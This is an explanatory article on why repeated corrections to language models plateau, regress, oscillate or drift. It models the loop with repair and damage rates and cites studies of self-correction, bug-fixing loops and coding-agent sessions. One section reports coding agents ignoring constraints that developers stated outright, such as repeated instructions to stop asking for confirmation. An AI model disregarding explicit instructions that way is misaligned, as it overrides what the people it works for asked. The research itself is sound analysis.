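# Why repeated corrections to a language model sometimes fail to reach the intended result

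## What a correction loop is and how it can fail

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time predicting what should come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a person asks one for writing or code, the first result is often close but wrong in places. The person says what is wrong, reads the new version, and says what is still wrong. This exchange is a correction loop, and one correction together with the revision that follows it is a round. The loop converges if it reaches a result that meets every requirement the person has and later rounds leave that result intact.

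Some correction loops reach the intended result in a round or two. Others stall, break things that were right, alternate between versions, or drift gradually from the request. Around 2023, researchers mostly asked whether a model could correct its own answers without human help. By 2026, several groups were tracking whole sequences of revisions to see where they end up.

For example, the organiser of a pottery class wants a notice for the library's noticeboard. It must state the price (£15) and the date (12 March), stay under 150 words and have a plain tone.

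### From the intention to the revision

The organiser's request states only part of what she intends. She asks for a notice for a pottery class on 12 March at £15 a head. She leaves out the length limit and the plain tone, possibly because she will only think of them when she sees a draft that gets them wrong. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this gap between what people intend and the prompt they write the "gulf of envisioning".

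The model then has to fill in the open points when it answers, for example by writing 190 words in a jolly tone. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes how a model can silently assume facts it never asked for and then answer confidently. Such an assumption affects every later turn, and the person may see it only in the final answer, if at all.

Next the organiser reads the draft and notices some of the ways it differs from what she had in mind. She sees that it is too long but misses that "£15" has become "from £15", which suggests that some places cost more. Then she describes some of what she noticed, but her words, "too long, tighten it up", leave room for interpretation. *NeuroSync* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found both problems in the coding conversations of six people with little programming experience. These people missed faults in code they could not fully follow,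 and they asked for an outcome without saying what to change. A notice is much easier to check than code, so the organiser should miss less, but she will probably still miss something.

Finally, the model reads the whole conversation, which now consists of the request, the first draft and the correction, and writes a revision. It can only guess at any part of the organiser's intention that is not in that text.

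### What a correction does to the model

A correction adds to the text a model reads but does not change the model itself. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and they stay fixed during a conversation. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* divides everything a model can draw on into these weights and the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The chat software sends the whole conversation again at every turn, so the model reads "too long" together with the 190-word draft. Features that remember a person's preferences also work through text. The model saves a note, and the software adds it to the context of the next conversation.

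The context has a maximum size, which Anthropic's *Context windows* gives as up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) on current Claude models. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can replace its earlier part with a summary, which may shorten a correction from the third round to half a sentence or omit it.

When a model returns a complete new notice, it writes every sentence again, whereas a word processor leaves unedited sentences as they are. The price and date stay the same only if the model reproduces them. Some coding tools avoid this by having the model specify a passage and its replacement, which a program then swaps in.

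The model also draws its answers partly at random. For each next token it computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate $i$, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one candidate according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidates score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$ and 62% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100%, so in theory the same context should always give the same answer.

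In practice, a model's answers to the same request can still vary at temperature 0. The programmer Simon Willison relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches, and the results vary with the batch size, which depends on the load. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that about 24% of outputs at temperature 0 were distinct for the small model GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, while at 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), these differences compound over a conversation because each answer becomes part of what the model reads next. Developers can also no longer always turn the temperature down. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave the setting out of their requests.

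If the organiser sent the same correction twice from the same point in the conversation, she could get a good 140-word notice one time and a notice without a date the other. She normally sees only one of the two.

### Where corrections come from

The organiser could correct the notice herself. She could also run a word counter and a search for the price and date, then give the model the results. Or she could ask the model to check its own notice and fix any mistakes. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an early survey, made a similar distinction between feedback from people, from other sources outside the model and from the model itself. Experimenters have good reason to prefer programs and self-review, since software can run thousands of loops and score every draft, while people are slow and get tired.

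Such experiments are still relevant to correction loops with people, because a correction from any source reaches the model as text in its context, and the model samples a revision with its weights unchanged. If a model revises badly even after an exact and complete correction, vague human wording cannot fully explain failures in ordinary use.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, built an experiment on that reasoning, with some tasks much like the notice. In one set of tasks, the model had to hit an exact word count while keeping certain words and phrases. After each draft, a program reported everything still wrong, including how many words to add or remove, and the model could revise up to eight times. Averaged over three sets of tasks, success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Differences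 in the first draft did not account for the gaps. When four small models revised identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B still succeeded at least 42 percentage points more often than any of the other three.

The two top scores are a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from experiments on older and smaller models. On short texts that a program can check completely, the strongest models of mid-2026 almost always act on an exact correction. When a correction loop with one of these models fails on a notice, the cause is more likely to be something the organiser did not state or did not see.

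A person differs most from a program in that half. The word counter applies the same rule to every draft, while the organiser may notice the length in one round and the tone only in the third. But no simple program measures plainness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks correction signals by reliability, from proof checkers through tests and judging models down to a model's own confidence. It adds that even passing every test does not establish that a program is correct. A person has no obvious place in that ranking, because only the organiser knows what the notice is for, but she counts words less reliably than a short program does.

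Self-review adds no information from outside the model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models of that time did not improve their reasoning by reviewing it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly review short programs without tests or a stated goal, and the models kept reporting bugs in programs that had none. People sometimes give similar corrections, such as "Make it better", which implies that something is wrong without saying what. The self-review experiments are probably a closer guide to the effect of such messages than the experiments with exact reports. Self-review can also happen inside a loop with a person. Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2 starting helper agents to check its own work when developers set it to high effort on coding tasks.

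### Four shapes of failure

Suppose the first draft of the notice has 190 words, the right price and date, and a tone slightly too jolly.

In a plateau, errors remain and further corrections do not reduce them. The organiser says the text is too long and gets 171 words, says so again and gets 168, and after that the count hardly changes. Jiang and colleagues measured one source of this directly by holding a draft fixed and varying only how many words they asked the model to add or remove. For one model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for every request they tried between cutting ten words and adding twenty. Loops without outside input also stall. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which the text changed less and less over ten rounds of self-critique. In another version of the experiment, a single outside check at the third round led to larger changes again.

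A regression is a revision that breaks something that was right. For example, the model shortens the notice to 140 words, as the organiser wanted, but cuts the sentence that gave the date. She may not notice, because she was checking the length. In the bug-fixing loops of Wang-Lin and colleagues, working programs also stopped working after the model "fixed" a fault that did not exist.

Oscillation occurs only when at least two requirements conflict, or when the model treats them as if they did. The organiser asks for a line on what the £15 covers, and the model adds it, which brings the notice to 158 words, over the 150-word limit. She says the notice is too long, and the model removes the line. She then asks for it back. Each revision satisfies the latest correction and undoes the one before. If the line cannot fit within the limit, no notice can meet all her requirements and the loop cannot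 converge. Usually, though, shortening another sentence would make room for the line.

Models can also oscillate without anyone correcting them. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The even-numbered versions came to resemble one another, and so did the odd-numbered ones. In the self-review loops studied by Wang-Lin and colleagues, some programs alternated indefinitely between a correct version and an incorrect one.

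Drift is harder to catch because each revision changes little. In round four "a pottery class" becomes "a relaxed pottery class", in round six a sentence about meeting new people appears, and by round nine the notice invites readers to discover their creative side. The price, date and length are still right, but the plain tone is gone. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran an extreme version, with 12-turn loops in which the model saw only its own last output and a short instruction. Told to make code faster each time, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of tasks at the first turn. The stronger models' pass rates then fell quickly, often to almost nothing by the fourth turn. The task description was no longer in the context by then, so the model could not check the code against it. In an ordinary chat the request stays in the context, so one would expect slower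 drift.

These types of failure can overlap. If a date disappears, returns on request and then disappears again, each disappearance is a regression and the whole sequence is an oscillation.

### Settling on a result and settling on the right one

Researchers borrow much of their vocabulary for loops from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where a process converges when it stops changing. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), for example, draws on work that classifies loops by whether the text settles on one version, oscillates or keeps moving to new versions. This classification covers only how the text changes, so a notice that settles at 168 words counts as converged even if that is the wrong length. Of the exact-length loops that failed in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 55.4% ended with three identical drafts in a row, although the program had reported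 the remaining error each time. Another 13.6% ended in a repeating cycle of two to four drafts.

A loop also ends when the person accepts a draft, and people sometimes accept drafts that don't satisfy them. The organiser who pins up a notice reading "from £15" has ended her loop without converging. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that as a chat grows, it becomes hard to tell which requests the model has met. The study gave 20 people a writing task and compared an ordinary chat window with one that tracked each goal. With the tracking, participants spent less time and effort reaching their goals.

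A loop can also fail after it has reached the right result, and many experiments cannot show this. Jiang and colleagues stopped each loop at the first draft that passed every check, which is sensible for measuring success but leaves out any later damage. Once her notice is right, the organiser may well ask for one more line about parking. The model then processes the whole notice again and could damage parts that were already correct.

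The organiser's intention can also change, as Zhang and colleagues saw in their users' conversations. If she decides in round five that a warmer tone would suit the notice after all, the warmer notice is a success. It would be hard to tell from the transcript alone whether she had changed her mind or the notice had drifted and she had given up correcting it.

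## The arithmetic of repair, damage and cycles

Two probabilities explain a good deal of what happens in a correction loop. The repair rate, $r$, is the probability that a wrong result becomes right in one round. The damage rate, $d$, is the probability that a right result becomes wrong in one round. (Papers on the subject use the same Greek letters for different things. In one, α is the repair rate, and in another it is the speed at which the loop settles.)

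### Two rates and a limit

Imagine a hundred organisers, each with her own draft of the pottery notice, and suppose that $r$ and $d$ are the same for every draft in every round. Let $p_t$ be the share of drafts that are right after round $t$. After the next round, the right drafts are the ones that were right and survived, plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-d)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t) = r + (1-r-d)\,p_t$$

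The share stops changing when repairs balance damage, so that $r(1-p) = d\,p$. Solving for $p$ gives the limit:

$$p^* = \frac{r}{r+d}$$

Since $p^*$ satisfies the first equation too, subtracting it from both sides leaves $p_{t+1} - p^* = (1-r-d)(p_t - p^*)$. Each round therefore multiplies the gap to the limit by the same factor, and after $t$ rounds:

$$p_t = p^* + (1-r-d)^t\,(p_0 - p^*)$$

Suppose the repair rate is $r = 0.30$, the damage rate is $d = 0.10$, and 50 of 100 drafts start out right. In the first round, 45 of the 50 right drafts stay right and the model repairs 15 of the 50 wrong ones, so 60 are right. The total rises to 66 and then 69.6 over the next two rounds, approaching a limit of 75. The gap to that limit is multiplied by 0.6 each round, going from 25 to 15 to 9 to 5.4.

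Individual notices keep changing between right and wrong even after the average number of right drafts levels off at 75. Each round then breaks 7.5 of the right drafts and repairs 7.5 of the wrong ones, on average. A notice that has become right goes wrong again after an average of ten rounds.

The organiser can avoid this by recognising a right notice and stopping there. If she does, $d$ no longer matters, and the chance that she has a right notice by round $t$ is $1-(1-r)^t(1-p_0)$. With the same rates, that chance is 92% after five rounds, against 73% if she keeps asking for revisions.

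If $r + d$ exceeds 1, the factor is negative and the average alternates between one side of the limit and the other. With $r = 0.90$ and $d = 0.60$, the limit is 60%, and an average that starts at 50% moves to 65%, then 57.5%, then 61.25%. A model with these rates changes most of the answers it receives, whether they were right or wrong.

### Requirements that nobody mentions

The same arithmetic applies to a single requirement, such as the plain tone. If the organiser never mentions the tone, $r$ is zero, or close to it if the model sometimes restores the tone by accident. When $r$ is zero, the limit is also zero, and the chance that the tone survives $t$ rounds is $(1-d)^t$. At $d = 0.05$, it survives ten rounds about 60% of the time. This is the simplest form of drift, in which each round carries a small risk of losing the requirement and no later correction restores it.

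She probably has several such requirements. If there are five, each with an independent 5% risk of damage per round, the chance that all five are still met after ten rounds is only about 8%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since one jollier rewrite would damage several of them at once. The damage rate of a whole notice also rises with the number of requirements. With ten requirements at 5% each, it is 40% per round. Real software tasks often have more than ten requirements and suffer similar losses.

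Mentioning the requirement changes the result a lot. If the organiser starts objecting whenever the tone slips, and the model then restores it 80% of the time, the long-run chance of a plain tone rises from zero to 94%, with $d$ still at 5%.

### Testing the formula

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for models that review their own answers and tests it on eight models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and eight benchmarks covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and instruction following. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer five times, seeing only its latest answer each time. The researchers estimated $r$, $d$ and the starting accuracy from a single round, then plotted the formula's predicted curve with the measured accuracy. The measured accuracy stayed close to the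 curve across the benchmarks, a fit the researchers judged from the plots, and approached the predicted limit without passing it.

In a sharper test, the researchers set the starting accuracy themselves by giving Llama 3 8B answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right. Accuracy ended at about the same level every time, even when it had to fall from 100%. The formula predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if revision simply improved answers until the model reached the limit of its ability.

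The setting favoured the formula, though. The model never saw its earlier attempts, so they could not change the rates. Five rounds is also a short test. If a model closes half the gap each round, only an eighth remains after three rounds, and a curve that flattens at the right height will look like a good fit from then on.

### Why good first drafts are harder to improve

The limit, $r/(r+d)$, is also a break-even point, so another round raises average accuracy only if it is currently below that value, and lowers it if it is above. A model that usually gets things right the first time can therefore lose accuracy by checking its work, even if it rarely damages a right answer.

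*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits self-correction into confidence, the chance of keeping a right answer ($1-d$), and critique, the chance of correcting a wrong one ($r$). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo had $r = 24\%$ and $d = 3\%$, which by the formula gives a limit of about 88%. Its accuracy started above that limit, at 93.6%, and fell to 92.1% after it revised its answers. Llama 3 8B damaged 8% of its right answers, but it repaired 45% of its wrong ones and started at 71.0%, so its accuracy rose to 78.1%.

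*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that to break even, the repair rate $r$ must be at least $p/(1-p)$ times the damage rate $d$. Here $p$ is the share of results that are already right, $r$ is the share of wrong results that get fixed, and $d$ is the share of right results that get broken. The repair rate must therefore be at least 3 times the damage rate when 75% of the results are already right, and 19 times when 95% are. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, no repair rate at 95% can make up for a damage rate above about 5.3%.

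More recent measurements on open-weight models, which anyone can download, follow the same pattern. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 of these models review their own answers once. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also broke 19.1% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because only 17% of its answers were right to begin with. The 70B model started at 89%, so breaking 5.4% of its right answers was enough to lower its accuracy by 1.1 points. Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning.

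The rates of repair and damage can't be calculated from the change in accuracy alone. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, for example, reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one review. Reitich points out that the model could have broken as few as 8 right answers, if it repaired none of the nine wrong ones, or as many as 17, if it repaired them all.

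The wording of the request changes both rates. In their 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues tried three ways of asking Llama 3 8B to revise and averaged the results over three benchmarks. When they asked the question again, $r$ was 29% and $d$ was 9%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered these to 15% and 4%, and one that told the model to look for errors raised them to 49% and 32%. Only the ratio of $r$ to $d$ affects the limit, so a prompt that doubled both would reach the same limit faster. The error-hunting prompt multiplied repairs by 1.7 but damage by 3.5, so on the averaged rates the limit falls from 76% to 60%.

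On BoolQ the same prompt gave $r = 62\%$ and $d = 45\%$. Their sum is more than 1, so the alternating case does occur, but with a factor of −0.08 the alternation would be too small to notice after the first round or two. Zhang also compared five wordings on BoolQ, with 11 models and fixed first answers. All five lowered the average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed harder for a change added more damage than repair. An organiser who asks "are you sure there are no mistakes?" about a notice that is already right may run a similar risk.

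### A loop that fixes working programs

Most of the figures so far come from questions with short answers. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured $r$ and $d$ for whole programs, where a revision can change one line or all of them. They took 20 programming-contest problems at random and, for each problem, used 40 C++ programs that people had submitted. The typical program was about 40 lines long. A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test (23 on average) within the time limit.

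The two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 7B, each received a program, looked for bugs, fixed any they found, and then received the result as the next program. The prompt contained the program and a warning that it might or might not have bugs, but not earlier versions, test results or the problem the program was supposed to solve. In one condition, the model could replace a single passage per round to fix the most important bug. In the other, it wrote out the whole file again.

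These are the measured rates at temperature 0. The last column applies the limit formula to them.

| Model | Editing | First program | $r$ | $d$ | $r/(r+d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | single patch | right | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | single patch | wrong | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | whole file | right | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | whole file | wrong | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
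| Qwen2.5 7B | single patch | right | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | single patch | wrong | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | whole file | right | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | whole file | wrong | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

Damage exceeds repair in every row except the one for Gemini rewriting whole files that started out wrong. At temperature 0.7, damage exceeded repair in every case, but both rates fell below 2% with whole-file rewriting. This is probably because those runs could go on for 100 rounds, and most of the later rounds changed nothing important.

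The table also conflicts with the formula, which says the limit should not depend on the start. Gemini's whole-file rates imply a limit of 20% for loops that began with a right program and 58% for loops that began with a wrong one, whereas in the self-correction experiments with Llama 3 8B the limit did not depend on the start. Programs that the model has just broken evidently differ from those that a contestant got wrong. The freshly broken programs were easier to repair with single patches, which makes sense if the model sometimes undoes its last change. They were harder to repair with whole files, and it is not clear why.

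Single patches also produced far more cycles than whole-file rewriting, and these cycles were longer and took more rounds to begin. In one example, a line multiplied a total by `l - k + 1`. Gemini changed this to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Both times, it justified the change by criticising the formula it was about to insert. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep the logic consistent, whereas a patch often needs a second patch to compensate. They also suspect that the model has one preferred way of writing a given program and treats other correct ways as faulty.

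They then looked inside Qwen for what determines whether it edits. They asked it separately whether each program contained a bug, and recorded its activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on programs where it confidently answered yes or no. Subtracting the average for the "no" programs from the average for the "yes" programs gives a direction that roughly represents "this code is buggy". Adding or subtracting some of that direction while the model worked changed how readily it edited. When they subtracted enough, the loop stopped at once, so the model neither broke correct programs nor fixed wrong ones. When they added some, the model looked for more bugs, but it increasingly tried to replace lines that were not in the program. In a demonstration with a program that prints "Hello, World!", the model with the direction added wrote that the program was correct and also that it contained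 a bug.

So this direction mainly controls how much the model edits, and does not help it tell good code from bad. Adjusting it raises or lowers $r$ and $d$ together, much as the confidence and error-hunting prompts did. Better results need a higher $r$ relative to $d$, which requires better information about what is wrong.

### Fixed points and cycles

The repair and damage rates measure whether results are right, but not how the text changes from round to round. Suppose the model always gives the same output for the same input and sees only the latest version. Because there are only finitely many texts up to a given maximum length, some version must eventually recur, and the loop then repeats exactly. A version that the model returns unchanged is called a fixed point, and several versions that recur in the same order form a cycle. This argument does not apply to an ordinary chat, because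 the conversation gets longer every round, so the model never reads the same context twice.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* shows how repeated paraphrasing can produce a cycle of two versions. Each paraphrase has to differ from the current sentence, so no sentence can be a fixed point if the model follows the instruction. The paraphrase also has to keep the sentence's meaning, and the previous version already meets both requirements. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version, so that the new one had to differ from both, the cycle grew to three versions.

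They scored the pattern by how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 for identical text. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, while a single ordinary paraphrase would score about 0.32 against its source. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone cannot establish a cycle. They compared every pair of versions to see the alternation. The cycle persisted when they switched randomly between four prompts and between four models. Raising the temperature weakened the cycle, but the text became nonsense before the cycle broke. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

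An instruction to improve a text leaves room for a fixed point, since a good enough text needs no change. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, with an instruction to make the writing clearer and preserve the content. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a round in which nothing changed, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature 94% did, after 4.7 rounds. The average size of the edits, as a share of the text, closely followed this curve:

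$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923\,t} + 0.0070$$

Apart from a constant 0.7% of small changes, each round's edits were about 40% as large as those of the round before. This curve has the same shape as the two-rate formula, but it describes how much the text changes rather than whether it is right. Wu and colleagues have less evidence about whether it is right. They asked another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to judge ten of the abstracts, and it chose the final version every time.

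When a model samples its output, a text that has reached a fixed point can still change in a later round. At the default temperature, only 56% of the abstracts were unchanged in the tenth round, so many had reached a round without edits and then started changing again. At temperature 0, the figure was 92%, which fits the slight randomness that remains at that setting.

The wording of an instruction can greatly affect how much a model varies its output, and the effect is hard to predict. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to alter a small program 300 times in a row and counted the different versions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced an average of 269 different programs when told to "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", but 52 when told to "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", and nearly all of those 52 had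 the same structure with details swapped. Across 50 such wordings, half of the runs visited about ten structures or fewer, while a simple program that made random changes visited 143. Runs often cycled between two programs. The amount of variation also depended on the model. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 6 different programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced a new one almost every time.

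*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) reports both settling and wandering in a single model with 8 billion parameters. Over 50 rounds, an instruction to make a sentence more fluent kept the text close to one meaning, while an instruction to summarise it and negate its main idea led to a new meaning each round. Tacheny saw no oscillation, but he was comparing meanings, so text that alternated between two paraphrases would have looked like settling.

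These results suggest that a notice will usually stop changing after a few rounds of "make it better", while "try it another way" may return it to a version the organiser has already seen. But allowing a model to change nothing doesn't always prevent cycles. The bug-fixing prompt told the models to answer "None" if they found no bug, and with single patches they still cycled.

### Where the rates stop being constant

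The formula assumes the same repair rate $r$ for every wrong result. Suppose instead that half of the wrong notices have an easy fault, which the model fixes 60% of the time, and half have a fault that it never fixes. The repair rate is 30% in the first round, then falls to 17% in the second and 8% in the third, because fewer of the remaining wrong notices have the easy fault. Someone who had measured only the first round would expect steady progress, but progress would level off.

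Reitich tested how much the mix of easy and hard problems matters. In his main experiment, a model solved arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution, and he used rates from one set of problems to predict accuracy on another. When both sets had the same mix, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by less than one percentage point on average. When he changed the mix so that only one level of difficulty remained, the average error rose to 7 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to just under 4.

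The rates also depend on what else is in the context. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them ($d$ = 8%). When he added material on the same task from another model and changed nothing else, it broke 100 (28%). In a chat the context grows every round, so $d$ in round nine is probably not the same as in round one. He also used a chain of three models to check whether the rates of two successive steps combine as the formula requires. On average they nearly did, but for some groups of problems a transition probability was off by as much as 13 percentage points. The next model's result therefore sometimes depended on more than whether the intermediate answer was right.

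These loops differ from ordinary use mainly because nobody tells the model what is wrong. When the organiser writes "the date has gone", she gives the model information that none of the self-correction experiments supplied, so $r$ for the date should be much higher than the 35% that Zhang measured for the two Llama models. The strongest models' near-perfect results with exact reports, in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, support this expectation. Her correction does not fix the tone, for which $r$ is about zero. A realistic calculation would therefore need separate rates for each requirement, and these would change from round to round depending on what she notices and how she words it.

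## What a correction tells the model

When the organiser says "too long, tighten it up", she tells the model that the notice has too many words. She doesn't tell it which sentences to cut, that the limit is 150 words, that the price and date must stay, or whether the limit also applies to next month's notice. The model has to guess, and a wrong guess can lead to a plateau or a regression.

Corrections can differ greatly in how much information they give the model. Suppose the notice has ten requirements, and a draft either meets or misses each one, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. If the organiser writes "it's not right yet", she rules out only the one in which the draft meets every requirement. If she lists exactly which requirements the draft misses, she rules out all but one. Even then, the model may lack the information to fix the draft, since "the price is wrong"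 doesn't give the correct price, £15.

The model can often fill a gap in a correction from the rest of the conversation, though. "The date has gone" is short, but it is enough because the organiser gave the date in her first message. A gap matters only when nothing in the conversation fills it.

### How people correct coding agents

The best records of real corrections come from coding agents, models that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the September 2026 version of the data, developers pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, stopped to ask a question in fewer than 3% of turns, so most of the information it received about a developer's wishes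 after the first request came from messages about work it had already done.

Baumann and colleagues sorted developers' pushback into rejections, failure reports and corrections. A developer who rejects the work ("undo that") gives no reason. One who reports a failure ("it's still crashing") describes a symptom, and the agent has to find the cause. Only a developer who makes a correction supplies a missing fact or a new direction, for example by saying that the agent changed the wrong file. Even a correction may not be enough. In one session with a very low success rating, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting although the user corrected it several times.

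Pushback was most frequent, at 74%, in work on user interfaces and in a group of version-control problems that came mostly from a single project. Interface work probably drew so much pushback because it is easier to see that a screen looks wrong than to describe the right one.

The 45.7% is not an error rate, because the "correction" label also covers developers who changed their requirements halfway through. A small model applied the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback at all in 79 of 100 test messages. The data also miss most sessions in which the developer threw everything away, because those logs never reached the public repository.

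A recorded session shows how one agent responded to one person, but not whether another agent would have needed the same corrections. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore turned 109 recorded sessions into tasks that any agent can attempt. A language model plays the developer, following the agent's work and sending a message when needed. The paper counted each message that declared the work wrong as one correction and each hint of doubt as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections per task and solved 63% of the tasks, while MiniMax 2.7 needed 2.17 and solved 40%. Across the seven agents, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92.

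Weaker agents received more corrections because they gave the simulated user more to object to. The additional corrections did not bring them level with the stronger agents, but this doesn't mean that corrections do harm. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) also points out that the simulator keeps the content and order of the original developer's messages. Those messages answered a different agent's mistakes, so they may describe a new agent's mistakes poorly. *SWE-WhatIf* instead generates new replies from the developer's intentions and criteria.

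*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something. The paper attributed 15% of these episodes to an underspecified request and 36% to an agent that failed to follow a clear instruction, and could not determine the cause of 27%. In 38% of all episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated outright. In 27%, it misread what the developer wanted, as when one developer asked for pagination (separate pages to click through) and the agent built a page that scrolls without end. In 44% of those misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request.

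A language model assigned these causes and matched the experts' labels in only 72% of test cases, so the percentages are approximate. But the gap between 15% and 36% is large and suggests that fuller messages would prevent a minority of these breakdowns.

Some of the broken constraints concern how long an instruction lasts. Developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark a task as done only after approval, and had to repeat themselves when the agents didn't change. These instructions obviously apply from then on. "Make this shorter" could apply only to the current response or also to later ones, so a model that treats it as a one-off request has not necessarily misread it.

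### Vague and specific instructions

Javaji and colleagues tested whether specific instructions work better than vague ones in the 12-turn loops described earlier, in which the model saw only its last output and a short instruction. They used four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b) and 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and difficult mathematics. The vague instructions were all versions of "improve it", "make it better" or "refine it". In the specific loops, the researchers asked for more novel or more practical ideas, for faster or more readable code, and for either more detail on each step of a mathematical solution or an alternative method.

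To follow the changes, they converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

If $V_t$ is the output at turn $t$, drift is $1 - s(V_1, V_t)$, which compares the current output with the first, and volatility is $1 - s(V_{t-1}, V_t)$, which compares it with the previous one. Each measure is zero when the embeddings of the two outputs it compares point in the same direction.

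Ideas moved furthest. When told to be more novel, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with a drift of 0.73 and Llama 3.1 8B with 0.38. Llama's final answers were over 16 times as long as its first ones, but fewer than 9% of their two- and three-word phrases were new to the conversation. "Refine it" kept ideas close to the first output. Drift here means only distance from the first output, not from the request. A model that obeys "make it more novel" should therefore score high, and the score alone doesn't show whether the person wanted the changes.

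When given vague instructions, Claude wrote programs that grew more than 40-fold while their meaning hardly changed, and most of them stopped passing the tests. Specific instructions did not reliably prevent such failures. In loops where the instruction was to maximise speed, 90% of Claude's programs passed at the first turn, but the pass rate soon collapsed. A judging model's score for whether the code suited the size of the problem also fell, from 9.3 out of 10 to 2.4. The instruction to maximise speed doesn't specify when to stop or that the program must still produce the right answer.

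The pattern reversed in mathematics, where asking for more detail on each step brought Claude to 76% correct by the last turn and Llama to 82%, while asking for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20%. Both instructions are specific, but writing out each step probably gives the model a chance to find its own mistake. The ranking of the instructions is safer to rely on than the size of the gain, because 82% is surprisingly high for such a small model on problems chosen for their difficulty, and a Gemini model graded the answers.

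A specific correction helps only if it addresses what is actually wrong. If a notice is missing its date, for example, asking for "more detail" would not fix it.

### Describing the fault

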